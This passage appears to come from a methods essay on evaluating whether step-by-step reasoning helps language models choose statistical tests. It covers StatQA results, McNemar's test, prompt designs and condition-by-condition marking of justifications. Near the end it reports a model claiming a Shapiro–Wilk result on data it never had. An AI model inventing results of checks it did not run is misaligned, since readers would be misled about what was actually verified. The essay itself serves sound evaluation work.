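Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found large effects in the other direction. They began the replies of four models with "The answer is" and an open answer box, but did not limit the replies to a few words. Some replies contained reasoning inside the box, and others gave an answer, reasoned, and then gave a different one. When the first answer was scored, accuracy on open-ended mathematics fell from 83.8% with the reasoning mode only switched off to 32.8% with the added opening. On yes/no questions, it fell only from 83.9% to 74.7%.

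The format of the question also affected whether a model answered without reasoning. With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote explicit reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Lei and colleagues also rewrote one set of questions in different formats for Qwen3-32B. The model gave a bare answer to 62.5% of the yes/no versions, 10.5% of the multiple-choice versions and none of the open-ended ones. StatQA supplies a list of methods, whereas someone with a spreadsheet usually asks an open question, so a gain measured in one setting may not carry over to the other. At the least, every arm of the comparison should use the same format.

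The requested answer is usually the better baseline for advising analysts, because it is what they would get if they asked only for the name of a test. The forced answer is more useful for studying what written reasoning does. Reporting both, along with w, takes little extra work. Ariel and colleagues suggest that a team unsure which baseline it will use should split a small trial equally between the two. In their simulations, this split limited the loss from giving step-by-step prompting to the wrong models.

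### Testing the difference

Each question is asked in both arms, so the results are paired. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others under any prompt. The right test is McNemar's, as it is for the before-and-after version of the scooter survey.

Zhu and colleagues ran their experiments on a sample of 1,163 StatQA questions. Suppose that two prompts disagree in correctness on 70 of them, meaning that one prompt gets the question right and the other gets it wrong. The 70 is an assumption for illustration, as are the other counts in this table:

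| | Direct answer right | Direct answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned answer right | 488 | 45 | 533 |
| Reasoned answer wrong | 25 | 605 | 630 |
| Total | 513 | 650 | 1,163 |

Accuracy rises from 44.1% to 45.8%, a gain of 1.7 points. The 1,093 questions on which the prompts agree carry no information about which prompt is better, so McNemar's test uses only the 45 and the 25. Call these b and c. With the continuity correction, as in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), the statistic is:

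χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (20 − 1)² / 70 = 5.16

The p-value is 0.02. An ordinary chi-square test on the two totals, 533 and 513 correct out of 1,163, gives 0.40 because it treats the arms as if they had used different questions. Using it here would be an applicability error, the kind of error the experiment is meant to detect.

The standard error, which measures how much the gain would typically vary from one sample of questions to another, is more informative than the p-value. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the question-by-question differences. Here each difference is +1, −1 or 0, and with n questions the formula reduces to:

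SE ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(70 − 20²/1,163) / 1,163 = 0.0072

This is about 0.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 1.4 points, so the gain of 1.7 has an interval from 0.3 to 3.1. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a step-by-step instruction without worked examples changed the GPT models' scores by less than one point, which would be inside this margin. But the margin assumes that the prompts disagreed on 70 questions. If they disagreed on 280, it would double to about 2.8.

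When disagreements are few, the exact version of the test is safer. As *MameLoshnLM* (2026) explains, it treats each disagreement as a coin toss, equally likely to favour either side. Five disagreements that all favour reasoning give p = 0.06 and six give p = 0.03, so a test with fewer than six disagreements can never reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

### How many questions, and how independent

A comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a gain if the true gain is about 2.8 standard errors. At the assumed rate of disagreement, that is 2 points with 1,163 questions and about 7 points with 100 home-made questions, so a small trial can reliably detect only a large gain. In Miller's example, where scores vary more, detecting a gain of 3 points takes 969 questions.

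These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but StatQA's questions come from only 36 tables, and a model that misreads one table may get many related questions wrong. Miller shows how to adjust the standard error for such clusters. On a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions per passage, the adjusted standard error of a model's score was three times the unadjusted one. If the same factor applied to the example above, the margin would grow from 1.4 points to about 4.3, and the 1.7-point gain could no longer be distinguished from zero. A matched pair is also a cluster, because its two versions share nearly all their text.

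Testing more arms raises the chance of a false alarm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) calculates that comparing four models takes six pairwise tests, with a chance of up to 26% of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. By the same formula, five arms take ten tests and the chance is about 40%. The simplest remedy is to name one main comparison in advance, such as reasoning first against a requested answer, and treat the rest as exploratory.

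### Repeated runs and several wordings

Models usually pick each token partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt can choose different tests. Some of the 70 disagreements could arise this way even if reasoning had no effect. Running the direct prompt twice shows how many answers change by chance.

Repeating each question several times in each arm and averaging its scores reduces this noise. For questions that range evenly from very easy to very hard, Miller calculates that two answers per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four by half. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two thirds in this example, because the variance from the choice of questions remains. The evaluator should average within each question before computing the standard error, because answers to the same question are not independent. The paired standard error still works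 with these averages, but McNemar's test does not.

Miller advises against saving computation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls the randomness, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. At a lower temperature, a model that now picks the right test six times out of ten could pick it every time, and one that now picks it four times out of ten could stop picking it at all.

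The wording of the prompt can affect the result more than chance does. Ariel and colleagues tried four versions of the sentence that asks for a direct answer. On GSM8K, with the same models and questions, requested answers were more accurate than forced ones by an average of 8.0, 17.8, 6.8 or 12.9 points, depending on the version. Changing this sentence reversed the order of 13% of model pairs, while changing the phrase that asks for step-by-step reasoning reversed only about 2%. Evaluators who vary only the request for reasoning are therefore varying the wording that affects the results less. Averaging over several wordings of each request would give a more dependable result.

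### Counting format failures separately

A model can choose the right test and still score zero if the scoring program cannot read its reply. This inflates the measured gain from explaining if the direct-answer prompt produces more unreadable replies. When asked for direct answers on GSM8K, a large Qwen3.5 model usually wrote the answer without the required box. Under strict scoring, its direct answers scored 11.4%, and step-by-step prompting appeared to add 85.4 points. When Ariel and colleagues also accepted correct answers in the wrong format, the direct-answer score rose to 40.2% and the gain fell to 56.8 points.

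Long reasoning can also fail by reaching the token limit before the reply is finished. The researchers allowed eight models with a built-in reasoning mode up to 30,720 tokens and counted any unfinished reply as wrong. One model hit the limit on 42% of GSM8K questions and scored 55%, compared with 96% with ordinary step-by-step prompting. Its low score is therefore a poor measure of how well it reasons when it finishes.

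Leaving out the failed replies can be just as misleading. In one part of the housing study, a Mistral model gave valid replies to all four versions of the prompt for only 29 of 180 matched sets, and all 29 described Democratic voters. Results from those 29 alone would have applied to a different population. In a test of method choice, the missing replies might come mostly from complicated designs, which would leave the easy questions. It is better to keep every question in the main analysis, count failures as wrong, and report the number of failures in each arm, along with a second score that accepts any readable answer. Zhu and colleagues similarly list invalid answers as a separate type of error.

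### Leaving room for improvement

Shukla and colleagues' 20 scenarios left no room to measure a gain, and the same problem can affect only some of the models in an experiment. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) compares six models with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. Overall accuracy rose from 80.3% to 99.3%, but two Claude models were right in all 500 trials in both settings. The paper labels these two "untestable" instead of reporting that reasoning had no effect on them.

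The most useful questions about choosing a statistical method are those in which a condition rules out the obvious test, such as StatQA's hard questions or the 34-child version of the scooter survey. An evaluator can select them by the conditions in the answer key or by how often other models fail them. Keeping the questions that the model got wrong with the direct prompt would bias the comparison, because some of those errors were due to chance and would disappear on a second attempt with any prompt. Reasoning would then appear to help even if it did nothing.

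## Which prompts improve the choice of method

Analysts can try to improve a model's choice of method by adding to the prompt a general instruction to reason step by step, a worked example, the rules for when each method applies, or a table of conditions for the model to fill in. The most direct evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues (2024), who gave seven models the same 1,163 StatQA questions with different prompts. Supplying the rules produced the best score for six of the seven models, while asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference. They did not test a table of conditions, and there seems to be no comparable experiment on current models.

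All the prompts listed the available methods by type of task, described the columns and asked for one answer in JSON, a fixed format that software can read. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered fully correctly:

| Model | No example | No example, step by step | One example | One example with reasoning | One example plus rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 44.7 | 49.4 | 48.7 | 64.8 |
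| GPT-4 | 42.4 | 43.3 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 53.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 37.4 | 38.2 | 40.8 | 39.6 | 49.4 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 23.6 | 22.0 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| LLaMA-3 8B Instruct | 13.7 | 11.6 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 27.8 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 9.3 | 9.0 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 20.3 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 8.1 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 16.1 |

### Asking for steps

Adding a sentence that begins "Let's work this out in a step-by-step way" to prompts without an example raised the GPT models' scores by less than one point. It lowered the scores of Meta's Llama models, which are smaller, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Three of the four Llama models gave slightly more invalid answers and chose the wrong columns slightly more often. Their losses were largest on descriptive statistics, the easiest task, where LLaMA-3 8B Instruct's score fell by 11.6 points.

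Written steps can help only if they come before the answer, and the StatQA prompt may have discouraged them. It required a reply containing only the JSON answer, and in the printed template a cue for that answer comes directly after the step-by-step sentence. A model that followed the cue would have answered at once, so the "reasoned" answers may have contained hardly any reasoning. Many other comparisons have the opposite problem, because their direct answers contain hidden reasoning. The StatQA results show that the step-by-step sentence adds little to a prompt with a strict answer format, but they are weaker evidence about reasoning itself.

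Tests on other subjects also suggest that telling a model to think step by step helps less than it did in 2022. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that the instruction modestly improved the average performance of models without built-in reasoning but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models improved only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer to answer.

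### Showing a worked example

One example without reasoning raised the GPT models' scores by 3.4 to 5.6 points and the Llama models' by 6.9 to 14.5. Zhu and colleagues wrote one example for each of the five types of task and picked among them at random, so the example usually showed a different type of task from the question. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from showing the model what a valid reply looks like.

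Including an example in the prompt can also reduce accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on contingency tables fell from 31.3% to 12.5% when the prompt included an example, although its accuracy on variance tests rose from 12.7% to 26.2%. The cause is unclear, but the model may have copied the number of methods in the example instead of working out how many applied.

Adding written reasoning to the example hardly changed the scores. The GPT models lost 0.5 to 1.1 points, and the Llama models changed by at most half a point. The one example that Zhu and colleagues print in full, a question about television advertising and sales, may help explain this. Its reasoning identifies the two relevant columns, states that both are numerical, that 200 rows are enough and that there is no third variable to control for, and then lists the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations. It never mentions that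 the column information marks both variables as non-normal. The only correlation method it leaves out is partial correlation, which needs a control variable. StatQA's hard questions require the model to detect when a method fails a condition, and this example demonstrates little of this.

A more useful example would show a method being ruled out. For the scooter survey, it could use the 34-child table with five non-riders, which rules out the chi-square test. If the prompt includes only this example, the model might choose Fisher's exact test every time. Adding the other 34-child table, with 17 riders and 17 non-riders, should reduce that risk because the chi-square test is acceptable there.

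The main difficulty with including an example in the prompt is finding a correct one. Brown and Spillias, in *Prompting large language models for quality ecological statistics*, recommend examples wherever possible but point out that a novice may not have accurate ones. They suggest attaching reference material instead, such as a tutorial that applies the method to a research question.

### Supplying the rules

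When the prompt includes rules for when to use each method, the model can check them against the question without having to recall them. Zhu and colleagues replaced the plain list of methods with one that included a short condition for most of them. For example, the list gave the Bartlett test and the F-test for normally distributed variables, and the Mantel–Haenszel test for data with a third variable to control. They added these rules to the prompt with one example, so the right baseline is the one-example prompt without the rules.

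The rules raised GPT-4o's score by 15.5 points, GPT-3.5-Turbo's by 8.6 and GPT-4's by 5.2. Three of the Llama models gained between 1.1 and 4.2 points, and LLaMA-3 8B Instruct lost 0.4. Larger models seem better able to use the rules. GPT-4o's gain is a net 180 questions. If exactly one of the two prompts led to a correct answer on 300 questions, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.8 points. Even if similarity between questions about the same table tripled the margin to 8.3 points, the gain would still be well above zero. GPT-4's gain is less certain. With 200 such questions the margin would be 2.4 points, but tripling it would make it larger than the gain.

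GPT-4o's results differed sharply by task:

| Task | One example | One example plus rules |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency table test | 26.6% | 65.2% |
| Distribution compliance test | 30.9% | 59.3% |
| Variance test | 34.4% | 46.3% |
| Descriptive statistics | 90.0% | 89.2% |
| Correlation analysis | 69.0% | 61.3% |

The rule for the Mantel–Haenszel test may explain part of the large gain on contingency tables. One of the wrong answers that Zhu and colleagues print includes this test for a question with no third variable, which the rule excludes.

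The loss on correlation is a net 13 questions out of 168. GPT-4 also lost 3.0 points on correlation, and LLaMA-3 8B Instruct lost 7.2 points there and 12.0 on descriptive statistics. On correlation questions, the rules reduced applicability errors in most models, but four models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, more often chose the wrong columns or the wrong family of methods. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra text obscured questions the models could already answer. If so, an analyst should supply only the rules for methods that are realistic candidates, leaving out normality tests, for example, when the data are a two-by-two table.

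Some of the overall gain may also come from learning the answer key's conventions. For example, the key accepts Kendall's correlation only for smaller samples, and following that convention raises a model's score without improving its choice of method. The rules also don't define "small".

Vague rules can also miss differences that matter to the choice of test. The StatQA rules reserve the chi-square test for large samples and Fisher's test for small ones. Both scooter tables have 34 children, so the rules select the same test for both, although the smallest expected count is 2.35 in one and 8 in the other. A useful rule names the quantity to check and the threshold, such as "do not use the chi-square test if any expected count is below 5". An analyst can also use a rule to settle a disputed point in advance, for instance by telling the model to use Haber's stricter minimum or to leave out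 Yates' correction. However, the model may follow a wrong rule as readily as a right one.

### What the models and the students got wrong

Zhu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into types:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invalid answer | The model repeats the instructions |
| Column selection error | It uses students' average grades when the question is about their test scores |
| Statistical task confusion | It suggests Pearson's correlation for sex and type of chest pain, which are both categories |
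| Applicability error | It uses the Bartlett test on data that are not normal |
| Mixed error | It picks a wrong column and adds tests that do not apply |

Apart from LLaMA-2, the models mostly made applicability errors and rarely confused one family of methods with another. Applicability errors remained common even when the prompt supplied the rules. The prompt's layout may have contributed, because it listed all the tests in a family on one line. A model that recognised a question about variances could copy all four tests from that line, which would be correct for an easy question but an applicability error on a hard one.

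The researchers also tested six postgraduate students, three in statistics and three in other scientific or technical subjects. Each student answered one set of questions without references, then another with the same rules that the models had received:

| Students | Without references | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 23.3% | 53.4% |
| Other subjects | 18.1% | 34.5% |

The statistics students improved by 30 points, twice as much as GPT-4o, although practice on the first set may have helped. Their final score of 53.4% was level with GPT-4's score with the rules and below GPT-4o's. Each percentage appears to be based on 116 answers, which gives the students' final score a margin of error of about nine points. The uncertainty is greater still because there were only three students. This comparison is therefore weak evidence about statisticians in general.

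The low scores without references are also partly due to StatQA's marking, which gives no credit for a partial list of methods. Neither group answered any variance question correctly, although most statistics postgraduates could probably name one usable test for comparing variances.

The students' most common error, unlike the models', was choosing the wrong family of methods, typically by treating a contingency table as a correlation problem. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people are good at judging whether a method applies, and that people and models could therefore complement each other. The error counts only partly support this. Few of the students' errors were purely about applicability, but a student who picks the wrong family cannot make that kind of error, so the small share does not show that the students would have checked the conditions correctly.

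### Training a model on the answers

The highest StatQA scores came from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of a task. Zhu and colleagues generated the training questions with the same program but from 42 tables that were not used in testing. They used LoRA, which adjusts only a small number of a model's parameters. Without any examples or rules in the prompt, LLaMA-3 8B's score rose from 23.6% to 77.1%, 12 points above GPT-4o's best result. LLaMA-2 7B, the weakest of the seven models, reached 66.7%.

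A small model can evidently learn to produce these answers without writing out any steps. But a model trained on this answer key learns its conventions along with sound statistics. It would learn when to leave out Kendall's correlation, and it might also learn to compare variances in different units. The 77.1% therefore measures agreement with StatQA and may overstate how well the model would advise an analyst. Most analysts could not use this approach because they have no collection of solved questions to train on.

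### When written steps should help

StatQA supplies the data types and normality labels, so a model has little left to calculate. The main difficulty is knowing which conditions each method requires and applying them. If a model does not know that the Bartlett test needs normal data, writing out more steps is unlikely to help. Rules in the prompt provide that information, which would explain why they helped so much more than asking for steps.

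Written steps can help more when a condition depends on an intermediate result, such as the smallest expected count in the scooter survey. Such questions are closer to the word problems on which Wei and colleagues found large gains, although the scooter question takes only a few operations.

Calculation in words has limits too. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Capable of Data-based Statistical and Causal Reasoning?*, introduced QRData, a set of 411 questions that come with data files. Of these, 142 are statistical, such as finding a 95% confidence interval for an average, and the rest are about cause and effect. The researchers tested GPT-4, in a version from late 2023, in four ways:

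| What GPT-4 did | Statistical questions | Causal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned step by step in words | 24.6% | 42.8% |
| Wrote one program | 72.5% | 36.8% |
| Alternated between reasoning and running code | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Used OpenAI's built-in code interpreter | 78.9% | 46.8% |

On questions with a numerical answer, GPT-4 scored 4.9% when it reasoned in words and 54.0% when it wrote a program. Part of the gap arose because Liu and colleagues had to cut large data files short to fit them into the prompt. But even on questions whose files fitted in full, reasoning in words did no better than writing a program. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 scored higher with words (57.3%) than with a program (46.0%).

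QRData scores the final answer, not the choice of method, and the experiment had no arm in which models answered directly, so it can't show how much the written steps helped. It does suggest that a model should check a condition by running code and then reason about the result. This requires a model that can program. Llama-2 7B's accuracy on the statistical questions fell from 20.4% to 7.8% when it had to write a program, but current models are far better at coding.

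Writing out steps sometimes makes a model's answers worse. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* reports that it hurt performance on visual recognition and on classifying items by patterns that have exceptions. Statistical rules also have exceptions, but textbooks state them, so the classification task is only loosely comparable to choosing a method.

*From Abstract to Contextual* tested 61 models on competition math problems rewritten as realistic stories. The reasoning was no harder, but accuracy fell by an average of 13 points. Most errors came from setting up the problem wrongly. An analyst's description of a study is also a story. For example, the model must work out from it that the riders and non-riders are different children. Stating such facts plainly may help more than asking for longer reasoning.

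### Asking for a table of conditions

Asking for a table makes the steps more specific. Each row gives a condition, its value in these data, whether the data meet it, and how that affects the choice of test. Readers are more likely to notice a missing or empty row than a condition skipped in prose. The model should fill in the table before it names a test.

A column for the value in these data could have helped with one of the failures reported in StatQA. When Zhu and colleagues asked for detailed reasons, a model justified the Bartlett test and the F-test by calling the heights and weights of Pokémon "normally distributed", although the column information listed them as not normally distributed. With the extra column, the model would have been asked to copy that label next to the condition. It could still have copied it wrongly, but a reader could have found the mistake in seconds.

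Nobody seems to have tested such a table on the choice of statistical methods. The nearest evidence is *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested four medium-sized open-weight models on 1,618 yes/no questions about law, medicine and finance. Its template asked for a conclusion, specific facts, an argument linking the evidence to the conclusion, and the conclusion again. Average accuracy was 83.9% with the template, 80.9% with direct answers and 78.6% with step-by-step prompting.

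This result may be due more to layout than to better reasoning. When Qian and colleagues removed the instructions to state the conclusion and set it apart, average accuracy fell to 51.0%. On the financial questions it fell to 35.1%, which is worse than guessing if yes and no were equally common. The scoring program may have failed to find many of the answers. The template also puts the conclusion before the justification, so writing the justification could not have influenced the conclusion, though one of the four models was trained to reason before it replies. The experiment supports asking for a clear structure but provides little evidence on whether a table of conditions before the answer would help.

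The table makes the reply longer, and Qian and colleagues warn that a structured justification may make a wrong answer more convincing. Four rows ending in "met" look like a completed check even if the model invented the values.

### Evidence from newer models

All the models in the StatQA experiment are at least two years old, and there seems to be no published test that compares a current model's choice of statistical methods with reasoning on and off. Wang and colleagues came closest in September 2026, when they asked 14 models to identify the type of statistical problem and the variables involved. Enhanced prompts brought only limited or inconsistent gains. The best model scored 63.2 out of 100 for overlap between its chosen variables and the correct set, so models may need help deciding what to analyse before they need help choosing a test.

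Newer models still make mistakes that a clear rule might prevent. On the fixed-answer questions in *StatABench*, two models from late 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 68.6% and 66.3%, and each got only 9 of the 20 questions on variance tests right. The researchers had altered many of the questions because older models answered them correctly, so the scores may understate how well the models would do on ordinary questions.

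*StatABench* also varied the software that organises a model's work, including how the model divides up a task and calls statistical tools. On 198 practical questions, the CrewAI framework raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 53.5% to 85.4% and GPT-4o-mini's from 25.8% to 68.2%. These gains are far larger than those from any of the StatQA prompts. But the paper attributes them mainly to better execution and coordination, so they don't show that the models became that much better at choosing methods.

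Newer models may also have learned the standard rules better than GPT-4o did, which would reduce the benefit of including them in the prompt. *StatEval* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on textbook problems and on problems based on theorems in research journals. GPT-5 scored 82.9% on the textbook problems. GPT-5 mini scored 57.6% on the research problems, and the paper reports averages above 60% for versions with adjusted reasoning effort. More reasoning may therefore help a little with derivations. Choosing a test for a small survey is a different task, and even complete knowledge of the textbook rules would not reveal which side of a dispute the analyst takes.

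### Two prompts for the scooter survey

A typical weak prompt would be:

> I surveyed schoolchildren about kick scooters and knee pain. Which statistical test should I use? Explain your choice step by step.

Many models would probably still suggest the chi-square test, which is right for this survey. But that suggestion would rest on guesses that both variables have two categories, that each child answered only once and that the expected counts are large enough. The prompt also has the model name the test before explaining the choice.

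Brown and Spillias observe that a human consultant starts by asking questions, while a model tends to answer straight away unless the user tells it to ask. Their own sample prompt, about fish and coral, states the type of each variable, the number of sites and the fact that the sites are clustered in regions. It then asks for several options. A strong prompt for the scooter survey can do the same and add the rules and the table:

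> I want to know whether riding a kick scooter is related to knee pain in primary-school children. I surveyed 134 children aged 8 to 12, once each, and every child answered yes or no about riding a scooter and about having knee pain. Riders and non-riders are different children. Among non-riders, 14 had no knee pain and 6 had knee pain. Among riders, 55 had no knee pain and 59 had knee pain. Before you name a test, fill in a table with one row per condition and columns for the condition, its value in these data, whether it is met (yes, no or unknown), and its consequence for the choice of test. If I had measured the same children twice, McNemar's test would apply. If each child appears in one cell only and the children's answers are independent, consider the chi-square test and Fisher's exact test. An expected count is the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total. If any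 expected count is below 5, exclude the chi-square test. Fisher's exact test is acceptable with small or large counts. Calculate all four expected counts, using code if you can run it. If a missing fact could change the choice, ask me about it. Then list every acceptable test, recommend one, and say whether you would use Yates' correction.

A good reply would contain a table much like this one:

| Condition | Value in these data | Met | Consequence |
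|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories per variable | Rider or non-rider; pain or no pain | Yes | Use a test for two-by-two tables |
| Each child appears in one cell only | 134 different children, surveyed once | Yes | Exclude McNemar's test |
| One child's answers do not influence another's | The prompt does not say how the children answered | Unknown | Ask whether they answered separately |
| Every expected count is at least 5 | The smallest is 20 × 65 / 134 = 9.7 | Yes | Accept the chi-square test and Fisher's exact test |

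The entry is deliberately "unknown" because friends might have filled in the questionnaire together, in which case their answers could be dependent. A model that writes "yes" in that row is assuming the answers are independent.

The strong prompt differs from the weak one in several ways at once, so a higher score would not reveal which change had helped. An evaluator could give the full facts in every version and vary only the rules and the table:

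| | No table | Table of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | Facts only | Facts and table |
| Rules | Facts and rules | Facts, rules and table |

StatQA never combined the rules with a request for steps, so it is unknown whether the combination works better than the rules alone. A small first trial could use the original scooter table and the two 34-child tables. A model that always answers "chi-square test" would be right on two of the three, and one that always answers "Fisher's exact test" would be right on all three, so the evaluator should grade the model's full list of acceptable tests as well as its recommendation.

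## Scoring a justification condition by condition

A table of conditions makes a missing or invented value easier to notice, but an evaluator still needs rules for marking it, and the same rules should work on ordinary prose. In the procedure below, the evaluator scores each deciding condition in the answer key separately, checking whether the model names the condition, whether the value it gives is true of these data, whether the stated consequence follows, and whether the reason rules out the rival methods. The evaluator also scores the chosen method separately.

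### How examiners mark students

Examiners already mark students in much this way. The College Board's *AP Statistics 2013 Scoring Guidelines* cover a college-level exam for American high-school students. One question gave a table of data on 8,866 adults and asked whether age group was related to eating at least five servings of fruit and vegetables a day. Students had to state hypotheses, choose a test and check its conditions, calculate the result, and draw a conclusion.

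For full credit on the choice of test, a student had to identify the chi-square test of independence and state and verify two conditions: that the sample was random and that the expected counts were large enough. Quoting the rule about expected counts was not enough; the student had to report the counts, or at least the smallest one (240.2), and note that it was at least 5. Students who added a condition that doesn't belong to the test, such as normality, lost the credit for expected counts even if they had verified them. The College Board applied a similar rule to a chi-square question in 2017.

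One student in 2013 wrote that all cells had values above 1 and that no more than 20% had values below 5. The College Board accepts this looser version of the rule, but the student gave no numbers and did not make clear whether the values were observed or expected counts. The student also didn't mention random sampling, so the examiners gave no credit for the step. The other three steps earned full credit, and the answer received 3 points out of 4, a total that doesn't show that the student had verified neither condition.

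### Four questions for each condition

The answer key supplies the list of conditions. For the scooter table with 34 children and only five non-riders, two facts decide the choice: riders and non-riders are different children, and the smallest expected count is 2.35. Suppose a model recommends Fisher's exact test. It explains that the groups contain different children, so the data are not paired, and that the smallest expected count is 2.35, so the chi-square test is unreliable. This justification passes on every point:

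| Deciding condition | Named? | Value true? | Consequence follows? | Rival ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The groups are independent | Yes | Yes: different children | Yes: use a test for unpaired data | McNemar's test |
| Every expected count is at least 5 | Yes | Yes: the smallest is 2.35 | Yes: the condition fails | Chi-square test |

Another model might recommend the same test "because the sample is small". This reason includes neither condition, and it would also wrongly rule out the chi-square test for the other 34-child table, where the two groups are equal in size.

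Naming the right concept is the easiest part for a model. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models 90 questions from four statistics exams. Accuracy on the 73 multiple-choice questions ranged from 55% to 78%. The researchers then compared the concepts in the explanations using a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. All the models discussed much the same concepts, and the researchers found no evidence that the concepts differed between right and wrong answers. This is partly expected, since anyone who answers a question about a histogram will write about histograms, even if they misread the one in the question. But it shows why an evaluator should not score explanations by searching for terms such as "expected count".

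The marker checks whether a value is true by comparing it with the fact recorded in the key. A general assurance that "the assumptions are met" fails because it gives no value. If the model did not receive the fact, the correct value is "unknown". In one StatQA example, the question was whether anxiety symptoms and alcohol consumption were independent in a table of 309 people. The model chose the chi-square test and Fisher's exact test, and its only reason was that both variables were categorical. Zhu and colleagues count this as a success because the key accepts both tests. The model could not have calculated the expected counts from StatQA's column information. However, it could have written that the chi-square test is suitable provided every expected count is at least 5, and a marker should give full credit for that.

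The consequence should follow from the value the model stated, even if that value is wrong. Suppose a model miscalculates the smallest expected count for the original 134 children as 4.7 and rejects the chi-square test. The value is wrong, but the conclusion follows from it, so marking both as wrong would count one mistake twice. The College Board likewise accepts later calculations that follow correctly from an earlier error. Separate marks also help the analyst decide what to change. The model should probably calculate with code if the value is wrong, and the prompt should probably include the rule if the consequence is wrong.

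A grader can quickly check whether a reason rules out a rival method by substituting the rival's name. "Use the chi-square test because both variables have two categories" is equally true of McNemar's test, so the reason does not help to choose between them. Adding that each child appears in only one group rules out McNemar's test. The model only has to rule out methods that the answer key excludes. If the key accepts two tests, the model can prefer one without showing that the other is invalid, and calling the other invalid would be false.

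### Omissions, contradictions and extra conditions

A reader who has only the justification can easily miss what the model left out. The marker should therefore go through the key's list and record every deciding condition the model never mentions. This is fair only if the prompt asked for the conditions, because a model told to give a brief reason may leave out conditions it would have stated correctly if asked.

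Contradictions need a separate record because each statement can look acceptable on its own. The reasons may conflict with the facts in the prompt, with each other or with the final choice. In another StatQA example, about two traits of 721 Pokémon, the model listed Pearson's and Spearman's correlations, then added an entry that described Kendall's correlation as missing, but its explanation covered only the first two. A reader cannot tell whether the model meant to recommend Kendall's correlation or leave it out. Zhu and colleagues comment that the model missed applicable methods, although their answer key accepts only Pearson's and Spearman's.

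Extra conditions are harmless if they are true and don't affect the choice. A false condition, such as a claim that the chi-square test needs normally distributed data, should count against the justification. Otherwise a model could pass by listing every condition it associates with statistical tests, since the ones that determine the choice would probably be among them.

A justification is sound if every deciding condition passes all the questions that apply to it, and if no contradiction or false extra condition affects the choice. This is a demanding standard, and it becomes more demanding as the number of conditions grows. If a model passes each condition 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that all K conditions pass is:

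P(all pass) = 0.9^K

If a model has a 90% chance of passing each condition, independently of the others, its chance of passing all of them is 81% for two conditions and 59% for five. An evaluator who compares prompts should therefore use the same questions for each and report both the share of conditions passed and the share of sound justifications.

### Three justifications from StatQA

Zhu and colleagues changed their prompt to ask for more detailed reasons and printed eight of the replies. They suggest that scoring the reasoning step by step would reveal more than accuracy alone. Three of the replies show how much the results can differ.

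The first is about the heights and weights of Pokémon. The model recommended the Mood, Levene and Bartlett tests and the F-test for variances, but only the Mood and Levene tests are correct according to the answer key.

| Statement | Mark |
|---|---|
| The question compares the variation of two quantitative variables | True, and it leads to variance tests |
| Height and weight are normally distributed | False: StatQA labels both as not normal |
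| All four variance tests therefore apply | Follows from the false value, but wrongly admits the Bartlett test and the F-test |
| No mention that height and weight have different units | Omitted: the comparison is meaningless |

Apart from ignoring the units, as StatQA's key also does, the model made one mistake, which was to treat the data as normal. If the data had been normal, all four tests would have met the key's conditions. The model did not confuse one family of tests with another, and nothing in its reasons suggests that it misunderstood what the Bartlett test requires.

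A reply about crop production in Nigeria and Bangladesh justifies the same four tests in almost the same words, saying that they compare the variances of "the two normally distributed variables". StatQA labels both of these columns as normal, so the statement is true and the answer key includes all four tests. The phrase also resembles the rule for the Bartlett test and the F-test that Zhu and colleagues wrote for some of their prompts. The model may have been repeating a familiar description of the tests in both replies without reading the labels. A marker cannot tell from the text whether it did, but can see that the statement deserves credit in this reply and not in the other.

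The second reply compares the variability of crop production in Nigeria and China. The model again chose all four variance tests, and this time the key accepts them all. Most of its reasoning is wrong:

| Statement | Mark |
|---|---|
| Both columns are quantitative | True |
| A Shapiro–Wilk test can check whether the data are normal | True in principle |
| The result shows that the data are not normal | False: the model had no data to test, and StatQA labels both columns as normal |
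| The comparison therefore needs non-parametric tests, which do not assume a particular distribution | Broadly follows from the false value |
| All four tests are non-parametric | False: the Bartlett test and the F-test assume normal data |
| No mention that both countries' figures come from the same four years | Omitted: the tests assume independent observations |

The two false statements cancel out. If the model had made the same false claim about the data but correctly treated the Bartlett test as assuming normality, it would have excluded that test and the F-test, and StatQA would have marked its answer wrong. Correcting only the statistical error would therefore have lowered accuracy. The claim about the Shapiro–Wilk test is also more misleading than an ordinary mistake about the label, because a reader could reasonably believe that the model had run the test.

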